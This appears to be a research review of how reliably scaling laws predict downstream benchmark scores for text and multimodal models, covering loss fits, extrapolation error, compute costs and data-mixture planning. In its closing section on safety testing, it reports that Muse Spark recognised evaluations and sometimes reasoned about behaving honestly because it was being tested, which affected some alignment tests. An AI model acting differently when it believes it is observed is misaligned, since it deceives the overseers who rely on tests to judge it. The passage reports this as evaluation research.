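Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks on which an earlier study had tested text models. They looked for tasks where the score is roughly a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as taking its exponential. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, fitted this description. They sorted the other 28 into five patterns:

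- Inverse: the score gets worse as the loss improves.
- Non-monotonic: the score changes direction along the way.
- Noisy: the score improves, but with large fluctuations.
- Trendless: the score shows no clear relation to the loss.
- Breakthrough: the score stays flat and then climbs, which makes it hard to extrapolate.

The 39% figure applies to one family of formulas. A logistic curve can describe a breakthrough once some models have passed it, and all-or-nothing scoring may have produced some breakthroughs. Some of the missing trends also come from the choice of models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group of models showed no trend because their losses were too close together, but a group with a wider range of losses did show a trend.

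Other results are harder to explain away. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, on a conversational question-answering test. The collection that looked better at a given loss depended on whether they measured loss on web text or code. They also compared ten tasks across two separate studies and found that three scaled differently. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, gave a non-monotonic curve in one study and a clean one in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

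### When equal loss means equal ability

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, asked when two text models with the same loss can be expected to perform equally well. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints and changed one part of the training at a time. For each setup, they fitted a curve relating the loss on general text, L_x, to the loss on benchmark questions, L_y:

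L_y = K·(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that a model trained on the given pre-training data can reach on x and y. Changing that data moved the curve substantially, but changing the tokenizer or the architecture moved it only slightly, even when the researchers replaced a transformer with Mamba, which has a quite different design. Model size, context length and optimizer settings had little or no effect.

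These results are compatible with those of Lourie, Hu and Cho because L_y is also a loss, which measures only how much probability the model gives to the correct answer. Accuracy on a multiple-choice question also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, so a smooth L_y does not guarantee a smooth score. Mamba's loss on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, followed the curve even though its accuracy never rose above chance.

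*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found a similar regularity in text models trained with several methods of stretching a limited dataset. All the runs fell on one curve of average accuracy against validation loss. The average covers five tasks, so it could hide irregularities in any one of them. For tasks on which small models score near zero, such as programming and school mathematics, the researchers measured the loss on the correct answer instead of accuracy.

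Two groups have since tried to make forecasts from small or early runs more dependable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted the loss of text models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the fit on one with 268 million. The scaling law did not show up with only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, and it became accurate only with 256. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut the squared error in the test model's predicted loss by 98%, but the study reports no corresponding error for benchmark scores. Even the loss was hard to extrapolate much further, because independent sets of 128 runs per size gave very different estimates of the irreducible loss.

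For the second step, *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on the finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. It checked this finding by comparing two transformer designs, and on several easy tasks the models of both designs fell on the same curve of accuracy against loss. It concludes that developers can use loss to choose between architectures even if they can't predict the scores, since the design that needs less compute to reach any given loss also needs less compute to reach the matching abilities. The argument fails when the data change, which is a serious restriction for multimodal work because developers often want to use small runs to choose the data mixture.

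Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replaced the fitted formula with a small neural network. It predicts the remaining scores in a training run from the scores in the first 20% and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens of text. They trained the network on 144 published runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. On 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves.

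The logistic curves were given the true loss at each later point, so their 3.56-point error comes entirely from the second step, predicting task performance from loss. This error was about four times as large for unfamiliar model families as for new seeds.

Hu and colleagues argue that an average loss discards useful information, and their detailed results partly support this. Across the ten rows of their main table, which cover nine tasks and the combined MMLU subjects, the network's mean error was 1.8 points, compared with 2.1 for a version given no losses and 2.8 for one given only average losses. Token-level information therefore helped a little, but most of the improvement over logistic curves came from using the early scores. A developer must complete the first fifth of the run to get those scores, so the method is better suited to deciding whether to continue a large run than whether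 to start it.

### Forecasts of multimodal scores

Forecasts of test scores for image–text models go back to OpenAI's CLIP (2021). CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions and does not generate text. It can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with a written description of each category and picking the closest match. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022), Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues trained open versions of CLIP on up to 2 billion image–text pairs from the public LAION collection. They fitted a power law relating error on each test to compute, then compared the exponents with those of OpenAI's models, which have the same architectures but learned from a private dataset.

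| Test | Exponent, LAION data | Exponent, OpenAI data |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | −0.11 | −0.16 |
| Harder variants of ImageNet | −0.13 | −0.24 |
| Finding images by caption, MS-COCO | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| Finding images by caption, Flickr30K | −0.19 | −0.10 |

Classification error falls faster with scale for models trained on OpenAI's data, while retrieval error falls faster for those trained on LAION's. Cherti and colleagues suspect that the datasets cause this difference, which would fit what Mayilvahanan and colleagues later found for text. The exponents for OpenAI's data were estimated from only three models, so their exact values are uncertain.

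Cherti and colleagues also predicted that ViT-g/14, which they had trained on only 13 billion samples, would reach 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet after seeing 34 billion. LAION later released a model trained for that long, and a respondent in a discussion on its Hugging Face page gave its accuracy as 78.5%.

The best model that Cherti and colleagues already had scored 78.0%. They predicted that the new model would gain 1.1 points over it, but it gained 0.5. Their error of 0.6 points was slightly larger than the error from guessing that the new model would match the old one. The forecast was for a "well-tuned" model, so imperfect training settings could explain part of the shortfall.

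A follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025), compared CLIP with another design, MaMMUT. MaMMUT overtakes CLIP at about 10^20 operations on ImageNet, but at far lower compute on image segmentation. Choosing a design from small-scale results can therefore be right for one task and wrong for another.

The closest thing to a held-out forecast for models that answer questions about images comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Transfers from Text to Vision?*. They attached the same kind of image encoder to 34 finished language models and trained more than 150 multimodal models from them with a single recipe. Their formula predicts the average accuracy P on 35 multimodal benchmarks:

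P = A·S + (B₀ − B_m·S)·ln D + P₀

S summarizes the language model's own scores on more than 200 text benchmarks, and D is the amount of multimodal training data. The other symbols are fitted constants. A positive B_m means that stronger language models start higher but gain less from each doubling of the data.

Li and colleagues fitted the formula to language models with up to 8 billion parameters and predicted the results for two versions of Qwen2.5-72B. At the start of the measured period, after about 12.5 billion multimodal tokens, the predictions were off by 1.92 points for the base version and 0.70 for the instruction-tuned version. These errors are close to the average of 1.29 points on the models used in the fit, so the ninefold increase in size barely reduced the formula's accuracy.

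But the forecast uses test scores where a scaling law would use loss, and it requires an existing 72-billion-parameter language model. Someone planning a native multimodal model has no such language model to test. Li and colleagues note that early fusion still needs testing. They also predict an average over 35 benchmarks, which is easier than predicting any one of them.

No published study appears to have used the losses of small native multimodal runs to forecast a larger run's score on a multimodal benchmark and then checked the forecast. Shukor and colleagues tested their forecast only on loss, and the benchmark comparison by Wu and colleagues used text scores under different data mixtures. The other multimodal results are fits to completed runs.

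### Good fits within a single recipe

Several of these fits are close. In the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), ByteDance describes both steps for a model that it built from a pre-trained language model and image encoder. The training loss on data for reading text in images fell as a power of the number of training tokens, with an exponent of 0.18. Accuracy on two benchmarks then followed the logarithm of that loss:

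ChartQA accuracy ≈ 0.714 − 0.097·log(loss)

InfographicVQA accuracy ≈ 0.532 − 0.149·log(loss)

Combining the two steps gives the gain in accuracy from more data. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the tokens adds 0.097 × 0.18 × 0.69, or about 1.2 points, on ChartQA and about 1.9 on InfographicVQA. ByteDance warns that such linear fits can hold only over a limited range, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. The strength of these fits is that each benchmark is matched with a closely related loss, whereas a loss averaged over all the training data would mix reading text with skills that ChartQA barely uses.

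*VIVAS* (2026) fits the average error on 27 multimodal benchmarks directly to compute, without using the loss. The error fell as a power law in two successive training stages, with exponents of 0.102 and 0.079, so ten times the compute would cut it by 21% in the first stage and 17% in the second. The average improved smoothly in both stages, but a forecast from the first would have been somewhat too optimistic about the second.

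In *Scaling Law for Multimodal Large Language Model Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report an even closer relation for fine-tuning. They evaluated 1,560 checkpoints of 60 models, with 50 million to 8 billion parameters, on more than 10 benchmarks. Training loss and downstream performance were correlated with an R² of 0.98, so the typical deviation from the fitted relation is about 14% of the standard deviation of the scores. If that standard deviation were 15 points, the typical deviation would be about 2 points.

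When models differ 160-fold in size, much of the spread in their scores is between very weak and fairly strong models, and a formula can get a high R² largely by telling these apart. A developer choosing between two similar recipes needs to detect much smaller differences. Fine-tuning data also usually resemble benchmark questions more than web pages and captions do, so the loss is probably a better guide to scores during fine-tuning than during pre-training.

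### When one loss falls and another rises

Because a multimodal model has a separate loss for each modality, a choice that lowers one loss can raise another. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* tested how this affects benchmark scores by training models with 300 million and 1 billion parameters on 56 billion tokens of text and captioned images. Six schedules used the same total amounts of each but introduced the captioned images at different times, from the start of training to after all the text.

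The table shows the two extreme schedules. MME and GQA consist of questions about images and are scored by accuracy. For DocVQA, which uses scanned documents, the score is the perplexity of the correct answer, so lower is better.

| Model and schedule | Caption loss | Text loss | MME | GQA | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300M, captions from the start | 1.149 | 3.41 | 67.0% | 41.0% | 3.88 |
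| 300M, captions last | 0.990 | 6.31 | 67.7% | 38.7% | 3.95 |
| 1B, captions from the start | 0.966 | 3.03 | 70.6% | 41.3% | 3.10 |
| 1B, captions last | 0.871 | 5.85 | 68.4% | 42.1% | 2.80 |

The models in the second and third rows have almost the same caption loss, but the larger one does better on all three tests. It also has a far lower text loss, because the smaller model spent the last part of its training on captions alone and lost much of its language ability. A curve of score against caption loss would predict nearly equal scores for the two.

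Across the six schedules, text benchmarks followed the text loss closely, with rank correlations of −0.94 and −1.00 for accuracy on a sentence-completion test. Image benchmarks correlated weakly with caption loss, and the correlations changed sign between the two model sizes. The researchers conclude that caption loss reliably predicts image benchmark performance only when the text loss improves too, and suggest that answering questions about images requires the abilities that both losses measure.

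That explanation is reasonable, but the test is small. With six schedules, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and the smaller model's accuracy on MME varied by less than two points between schedules. The larger model's DocVQA score did tend to improve as the caption loss fell, with a correlation of 0.80. Noise in the scores could be obscuring a real but modest relation.

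Forecasting the score on a multimodal task may require modeling it as a function of both text loss and image loss. Fitting that function takes more training runs than fitting a curve for one loss, and the runs have to vary the two losses separately. If the developer only makes the model bigger, both losses fall together, and the developer can't tell from the fit which of them improved the score.

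### The content of the captions

Zou, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Caption First, VQA Second* that multimodal models improve mainly with the amount of knowledge in their training data, and less with the number of tokens or the variety of tasks. They trained models with about 3 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens. In the baseline, 17% of the data was questions and answers about images. One variant replaced these with captions of the same images, and another with new questions generated from such captions.

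The average score over nine multimodal benchmarks hardly changed, at 0.602 for the baseline, 0.597 with captions only and 0.605 with the generated questions. Scores on individual benchmarks changed more. On MMBench, a multiple-choice test, the score dropped from 0.751 to 0.700 when the questions were removed, possibly because the model had less practice with the format.

In a second experiment with about 50 billion tokens, Zou and colleagues replaced ordinary captions with descriptions that compare two related images. A language model counted an average of 32 objects, attributes, relations and other pieces of knowledge per sample, against 22 in the ordinary data. The benchmark average rose from 0.593 to 0.602, and the average on the company's own practical tests rose from 0.397 to 0.440. Long descriptions of several images, which the researchers also designed to add knowledge, lowered the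 benchmark average to 0.572. They suspect that these descriptions were less closely tied to the images.

The two baselines seem to differ only in the length of training, and the one trained on twice as many tokens scored 0.602, compared with 0.593 for the other. Doubling the tokens therefore raised the average about as much as the richer captions did, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that token count matters little. Without repeated seeds, it is unclear whether a difference of 0.009 is more than noise.

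Zou and colleagues used one model size, so their results give no scaling curve, and they compare scores but not losses. Richer captions might lower the loss on the skills that benchmarks test, or they might raise the score at the same loss. In the second case, a developer would have to refit the curve of score against loss whenever the captions changed.

### What a score measures besides vision

A model can answer some questions about images from the text alone, using subject knowledge or a good guess. If this is true of 40% of a benchmark's questions, and a better language model raises accuracy on them from 50% to 80%, the total score rises by 12 points with no improvement in vision. When ByteDance selected science and mathematics problems for the later training of Seed1.5-VL, it removed those that a model could answer from text or captions alone. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*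 scored its models with and without the image, and the difference between the two scores better measures how much the image helps.

The same model can also score differently depending on the size of the image it receives. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, tested 26 finished models from the QwenVL and InternVL families on four benchmarks of high-resolution images, which they resized to between 224 pixels and 8K. They fitted the share of wrong answers with a formula like the standard scaling law:

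error = e + A/N^α + B/R^β

Here N is the size of the language model and R is the number of image tokens it receives. The typical deviation from the fit was about 4 percentage points. β, the exponent for image tokens, differed by more than a factor of ten between the two families. QwenVL produces many more tokens for larger images, while InternVL's count changes little. Pre-training loss can't capture the effect of R, since R can change after training has ended.

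Results on individual questions also differed widely, even though the average error was smooth. In about 31% of the pairs of question and model series, accuracy averaged below 20% across all sizes and resolutions. As compute increased, the probability of the right answer rose noticeably in about a third of these pairs and fell noticeably in more than a quarter.

Finally, most benchmarks of image understanding are written for models that follow instructions, but a model fresh from pre-training does not follow them reliably. In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, such models sometimes answered "yes" to every question and sometimes "no", regardless of the image. The researchers therefore turned each possible answer into a statement and checked which statement the model assigned the highest probability. ByteDance instead added a small amount of instruction data to pre-training, which made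 its evaluations more reliable. It also cautions that the scores in its scaling fits are not comparable with the model's final scores, measured after reinforcement learning.

The ranking of two models can change with the amount of fine-tuning data. In the fits by Li and colleagues, instruction-tuned language models produced better multimodal models than base models did when there was little multimodal data. Base models gained more from additional data and tended to overtake them, although not in every model family. A developer who compares two candidates after a short fine-tuning run may therefore choose the one that would perform worse after a longer run.

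## What this means for planning a training run

Before starting a large multimodal run, a developer has to choose a model size, a number of tokens and a mixture of text, images and audio. One calculation can give all three. The developer uses small runs to fit a loss formula for each modality, then weights the modalities by how much each one matters. A program searches for the combination with the lowest weighted loss that fits the compute budget and the available data.

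Every step adds uncertainty. Random seeds and poor tuning add noise to the small runs, which makes the fitted constants imprecise. Borrowing constants from another study doesn't help much, because allocation exponents differ too widely between studies. The search relies on the formula at sizes nobody has tested, where an abrupt change could make the formula useless. Benchmark scores remain uncertain even when the loss forecast is accurate.

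### How far the small runs reach

Extrapolation magnifies small errors. Suppose a developer measures the loss at two compute budgets, draws a straight line through the points on logarithmic axes and extends it to the target. Let t be the distance from the larger budget to the target, divided by the distance between the two budgets, both on the logarithmic scale. If the measured losses are off by e₁ at the smaller budget and e₂ at the larger, the forecast is off by

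error = (1 + t)·e₂ − t·e₁

With pilot budgets of 1 and 10 units and a target of 10,000, t is 3, and errors of 0.3% in opposite directions in the two pilot runs become a 2.1% error at the target. If the developer raises the larger pilot budget to 100 units, t falls to 1 and the error at the target to 0.9%. That budget is ten times what it was, but still only 1% of the target run's.

Fitting a floor (the irreducible loss) adds uncertainty. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) had only six points per system on the curve of lowest loss, over about a tenfold range of compute. It found that the floor and the slope traded off strongly, with a lower assumed floor reducing every fitted exponent. Yet even with the floor close to zero, the multimodal exponent for models with an image encoder was about twice the text exponent (0.144 against 0.073). A short series of runs can therefore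 be enough to compare exponents, even when it is too short to forecast loss.

Khandelwal and colleagues measured how much a wider range improves forecasts. They fitted their law to only the smaller models and used it to forecast the losses of their largest model, which has 8.3 billion parameters.

| Model sizes in the fit | Runs | Largest fitted model | Worst error at 8.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
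| 2 | 80 | 0.9 billion | 8.3% |
| 3 | 120 | 1.4 billion | 6.9% |
| 4 | 160 | 2.9 billion | 4.1% |
| 5 | 200 | 4.9 billion | 2.5% |

The last step, 40 runs at 4.9 billion parameters, used roughly three quarters as much compute as the 160 smaller runs combined. The whole study, with 268 runs, took about 300,000 hours on Nvidia GH200 chips.

For text models, Lourie and colleagues recommend doing most of the runs at the smallest sizes, though not using most of the compute there. If tokens grow in step with parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million. Small models also need more tuning. Only 7.9% of random settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. In their analysis, the error remaining after trying M random settings shrinks as M^(−2/γ), where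 γ is the effective number of settings that matter. With γ = 2, doubling the number of runs halves the error. They used this to derive a way to divide compute between model sizes, but have not yet tried it.

### What an error in the loss costs

Percentages of loss look harmless until they are converted into compute. Shukor and colleagues found that the loss of their native multimodal models fell as C^(−0.049). The compute needed to get from a loss L₁ to a lower loss L₂ therefore grows by the factor

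C₂/C₁ = (L₁/L₂)^(1/0.049) ≈ (L₁/L₂)^20.4

The average error on the held-out model was 0.55%. If a forecast is too optimistic by that much, the developer will need about 12% more compute to reach the predicted loss (1.0055^20.4 ≈ 1.12). The table assumes a $100 million run, with cost proportional to compute.

| Error in the loss | Equivalent compute | Equivalent cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 6% | $6 million |
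| 0.55% | 12% | $12 million |
| 1% | 22% | $22 million |
| 2.5% | 65% | $65 million |

The first row is roughly the largest difference between seeds that Khandelwal and colleagues saw, and the last is the size of their error on text for the held-out model trained from scratch. Both come from other models with different losses, so the conversion is only a rough guide for these two rows.

A wrong forecast wastes money only when the developer acts on it, for example by picking the worse of two recipes. Comparing two recipes is often easier than forecasting how well either will perform, because errors that affect both in the same way cancel.

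As models improve, each further 1% reduction in loss also takes a larger percentage increase in compute, because less of the loss is still reducible. Under the version of the law with a floor of 1.904, the loss falls from 2.74 at 10^21 operations to about 2.30 at 10^23. At that point, lowering it by another 1% would take around 45% more compute.

According to Wu and colleagues, matching the text loss of a $100 million text-only run would cost about $105 million with one multimodal token for every ten text tokens, and about $117 million with three. Adding those tokens to an otherwise unchanged run would cost more, $110 million and $130 million, so by this estimate the run would already use enough compute to match the text-only loss. The developer may still have to divide that compute differently between model size and data to reach the target. The 4.7% penalty at the lowest ratio is well below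 the 12% that matches a typical forecast error, so a single large run would be unlikely to show whether the estimate was right.

### A mixture for 120 billion parameters

Khandelwal and colleagues give a full example of such a plan. A hypothetical developer wants to train a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters, 29 billion of them active, on 15 trillion tokens. The developer has 15 trillion text tokens, 1 trillion image tokens and 500 billion audio tokens to draw from, and cares equally about all three modalities, so the program minimizes the average reducible loss.

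It arrives at 9.7 trillion text tokens, which leaves more than a third of the text unused, but 2.6 passes over the images and 5.3 over the audio. This much repetition goes against the researchers' own advice to stop at about two passes.

After the second pass, the plan trains on another 0.6 trillion image tokens and 1.65 trillion audio tokens. By their repetition formula, these repeated tokens add only as much as 0.17 trillion and 0.42 trillion fresh ones would, about a quarter of the repeated total.

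The published forecasts for the three held-out runs are enough to work out the law's remaining constants and compare the published plan with one that follows the advice and makes two passes over each scarce modality. The two-pass mixture would be 12 trillion tokens of text, 2 trillion of images and 1 trillion of audio. Its average reducible loss would be about 0.166 nats, against 0.162 for the published plan. Loss would be about 0.008 nats lower on text, 0.004 higher on images and 0.017 higher on audio, so a developer who weighted text about three times as heavily as images or audio would choose two passes. But the law's error on text in the held-out run from scratch was 0.061 nats, so it can't reliably separate the two plans.

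More than half of the predicted gain for audio comes from how the formula counts tokens, not from what the model learns from the repeated recordings. A modality's effective parameters depend on its share of the tokens processed, and a repeated token counts as much as a new one, so another pass over the audio would raise its effective parameters even if the model learned nothing from it. With the same constants, the formula predicts a slightly better result for a mixture with ten passes over the audio (7.5 trillion tokens of text, 2.5 trillion of images and 5 trillion of audio). The published mixture therefore does not appear to be the formula's true minimum, and following the formula further would lead to an absurd plan.

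The plan also extrapolates far beyond the fitted data. The largest runs in the fit used 150 billion tokens, a hundredth of the planned number, and about a thousandth of the planned compute. The researchers tested repetition only up to five passes over 5 billion tokens. The smallest models did almost as well with repeated data as with new data, but the gap widened as models grew. The law uses the same repetition constant at every size, so it probably overstates the value of repetition at 120 billion parameters. It may already do so within the tested range. Five passes over 5 billion audio tokens gave roughly the same loss as 10 billion fresh tokens, but the formula treats them as equivalent to almost 13 billion.

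Equal weights are also less neutral than they look, because losses measured with different tokenizers are not comparable. Khandelwal and colleagues present the example as an illustration. They describe their work as a framework for fitting scaling laws to a particular setup, and say the coefficients will change with the tokenizer, architecture and data. A developer could reasonably use the formula to narrow down the mixtures, then train two or three of them at an intermediate size.

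### Pilot runs that stop below a threshold

Small runs can also suggest that a model will never learn something that it would learn at full scale. This could happen with the pairing threshold in Ma and Narayanan's digit task. Suppose 5% of the pictures come with their recording, and a developer runs pilots with 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 pictures. The largest pilot has 2,000 pairs, half of what a model needs to start learning the sum in ten passes over the data. A full run with 1.28 million pictures would have 64,000 pairs, more than the highest threshold they measured.

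The developer would get no warning from the average loss. It levels off near 0.98 nats as the other digits improve, and a standard fit would give that value as the irreducible loss, which is actually 0.545 nats. The developer would conclude that the model was nearly as good as it could get, when 44% of the remaining loss could still be removed.

Existing laws forecast poorly in this situation. In Ma and Narayanan's forecasts of the digit task with full pairing, the six extended versions of published laws were off by 20% to 37%. The best laws with a threshold were much more accurate, but some of the runs they were fitted to had enough pairs to learn the sum, and a developer may not have such runs.

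Chance can produce the same false conclusion. Under their distribution, a run with 1,000 pairs has a 16% chance of learning to answer the questions about two photographs. If a developer tries three seeds, all three fail 59% of the time. With ten seeds, all ten still fail 17% of the time.

The largest pilot would be better if the developer paired all 40,000 pictures in it instead of shrinking everything in proportion. The run would cost about the same but contain twenty times as many pairs. Success would show that the model can learn the skill, but not when the skill will appear in the full mixture, because the threshold also depends on the skill's share of the total loss.

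### What the safeguards cost

Measuring a separate loss for each modality takes almost no extra compute. Scoring a token takes about a third of the compute of training on it. With validation sets of 100 million tokens for each of three modalities, like those of Khandelwal and colleagues, one round of scoring takes about as much compute as training on 100 million tokens. A hundred rounds would add less than 0.1% to a run of 15 trillion tokens. The developer can also split the losses by task or type of data to spot a stalled skill that a modality's average would hide.

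Of the expensive safeguards, held-out runs at intermediate sizes are the most useful. Before a $100 million run, one test at 1% of its compute and another at 10% would cost $11 million. Adding that money to the large run instead would lower its loss by about 0.5%. The tests are worth it if they are likely to prevent a larger mistake, such as a data mixture that raises the loss by 1%. They can reveal a wrong formula or a break in the curve up to a tenth of the final compute, but not a break beyond that point. Lourie and colleagues suggest using a few widely separated sizes and keeping the largest out of the fit.

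Repeating runs with other seeds is affordable only at small sizes. Two extra seeds for the 1% test would add $2 million, and two for the 10% test would add $20 million. Average loss varies so little between seeds that spending the $20 million is rarely justified. For an ability near a threshold, a few seeds may not be enough, whatever they cost, and the money is better spent on extra data for that ability.

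Testing saved checkpoints takes little compute, but they score worse than finished models because their learning rate is still high. If the main run keeps its learning rate constant, a developer can get several finished models from it by copying checkpoints and lowering the rate only in the copies. In a schedule like that of Shukor and colleagues, this final phase lasts 20% as long as the constant-rate phase before it. Models with constant-rate phases of 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of data would then need 18 units of compute as separate runs, including the final phases, but 11 as branches of one long run.

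None of these measures helps if the data or the starting point changes after the fit. The 6.7% error of Khandelwal and colleagues came in a run that switched from text alone to mostly images and audio. Li and colleagues found a similar limit in multimodal models built from existing language models. A scaling law based on model size and data described the Falcon3 models well from 1 to 10 billion parameters, but it failed across families because Llama-3.2-3B and Falcon3-3B followed different loss curves despite being nearly the same size. The caption law in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* also holds only up to a certain share of interleaved documents. A developer who goes past any of these limits needs new small runs, and should budget for them in advance if the plan has several stages.

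### What developers have reported

The best-known success is OpenAI's 2023 forecast of GPT-4's final loss, which it extrapolated from far smaller models. GPT-4 can take images as input, but the forecast was for its loss on OpenAI's own code. The result shows how well extrapolation can work for text-like data under a well-controlled training recipe, but it provides no evidence about images.

Later reports on multimodal products reveal less. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* gives fitted curves for loss and scores but does not compare any forecast with a result. The curves describe the 3-trillion-token training stage. A later stage of 240 billion tokens added video, programming and three-dimensional scenes, and allowed inputs four times as long. ByteDance says it built the model from pre-trained parts, rather than training it jointly from the start, because this made experiments faster and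 more flexible. For a developer who expects to change the recipe often, that speed and flexibility may matter more than a precise forecast.

Meta used small runs to judge a new recipe for a native multimodal model. *Introducing Muse Spark* (Meta, 2026) describes fitting a scaling law to a series of small models and comparing the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. It reports that the new recipe needs less than a tenth of the compute of Meta's previous model, Llama 4 Maverick. The announcement compares efficiency but gives no predicted loss or score to check against the finished model. Fortune (2026) describes Meta's plan as a "scaling ladder", in which each generation of models validates the last before the company trains larger ones. Each generation would then be both a held-out run and a product, but outsiders can judge the forecasts only if Meta publishes them before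 the results.

The same announcement describes an abrupt change after pre-training. During reinforcement learning, Meta rewarded correct answers and penalized long reasoning. On some tests, including the mathematics competition AIME, the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then shortened its reasoning sharply, and later lengthened it again as its scores rose. Meta calls this a phase transition. A forecast of pre-training loss does not predict such changes.

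### When to test for dangerous abilities

For safety, tests need to take place after an ability appears and before the model can do harm with it. Before releasing Muse Spark, Meta tested it with and without safety measures under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which sets out the threats to consider, the tests to run and the thresholds for deployment. Apollo Research, an outside organization, tested a checkpoint from shortly before the launch.

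Testing the finished model does not depend on any forecast. If an ability jumped late in training, a good test should find it before the public gets access. Testing a checkpoint from shortly before the launch gives slightly weaker protection, since later training could still change the model. The larger gap is that staff may use the model, or connect it to other systems, while training continues and before a release test has shown what it can do.

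Testers can also miss an ability if the model doesn't show it during testing. Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognized tests more often than any other model it had observed, and sometimes reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated. Meta followed up and found initial evidence that recognizing a test affected the model's behavior on a small subset of alignment tests, none related to hazardous abilities. Meta decided that this did not justify delaying the release.

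A framework can require earlier tests by tying them to compute, for instance one after every fourfold increase, which within a single run means four times as many tokens. That interval is wide compared with some measured transitions. In Ma and Narayanan's task with two photographs, going from 1,000 to 4,000 pairs raises the chance of success from 16% to 68%. The BAGEL model learned to make sensible image edits after about 3.5 trillion tokens. If its first test had come at 0.3 trillion, the next two would have come at 1.2 trillion and 4.8 trillion. The first two tests would have found little, and the third would have come more than a trillion tokens after the change.

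Testing more often would reduce the delay. In a run of 15 trillion tokens with a test after every 5% of training, a new ability would go untested for at most 750 billion tokens. Full safety evaluations involve outside experts and take weeks, so few developers could repeat them twenty times. Developers could instead run a small automated set of tests at each checkpoint and order a full evaluation when any score begins to rise. The set would also need short fine-tuning runs to detect abilities that a model shows only after further training. These runs take more compute but can reveal an ability before it appears in the model's ordinary answers.
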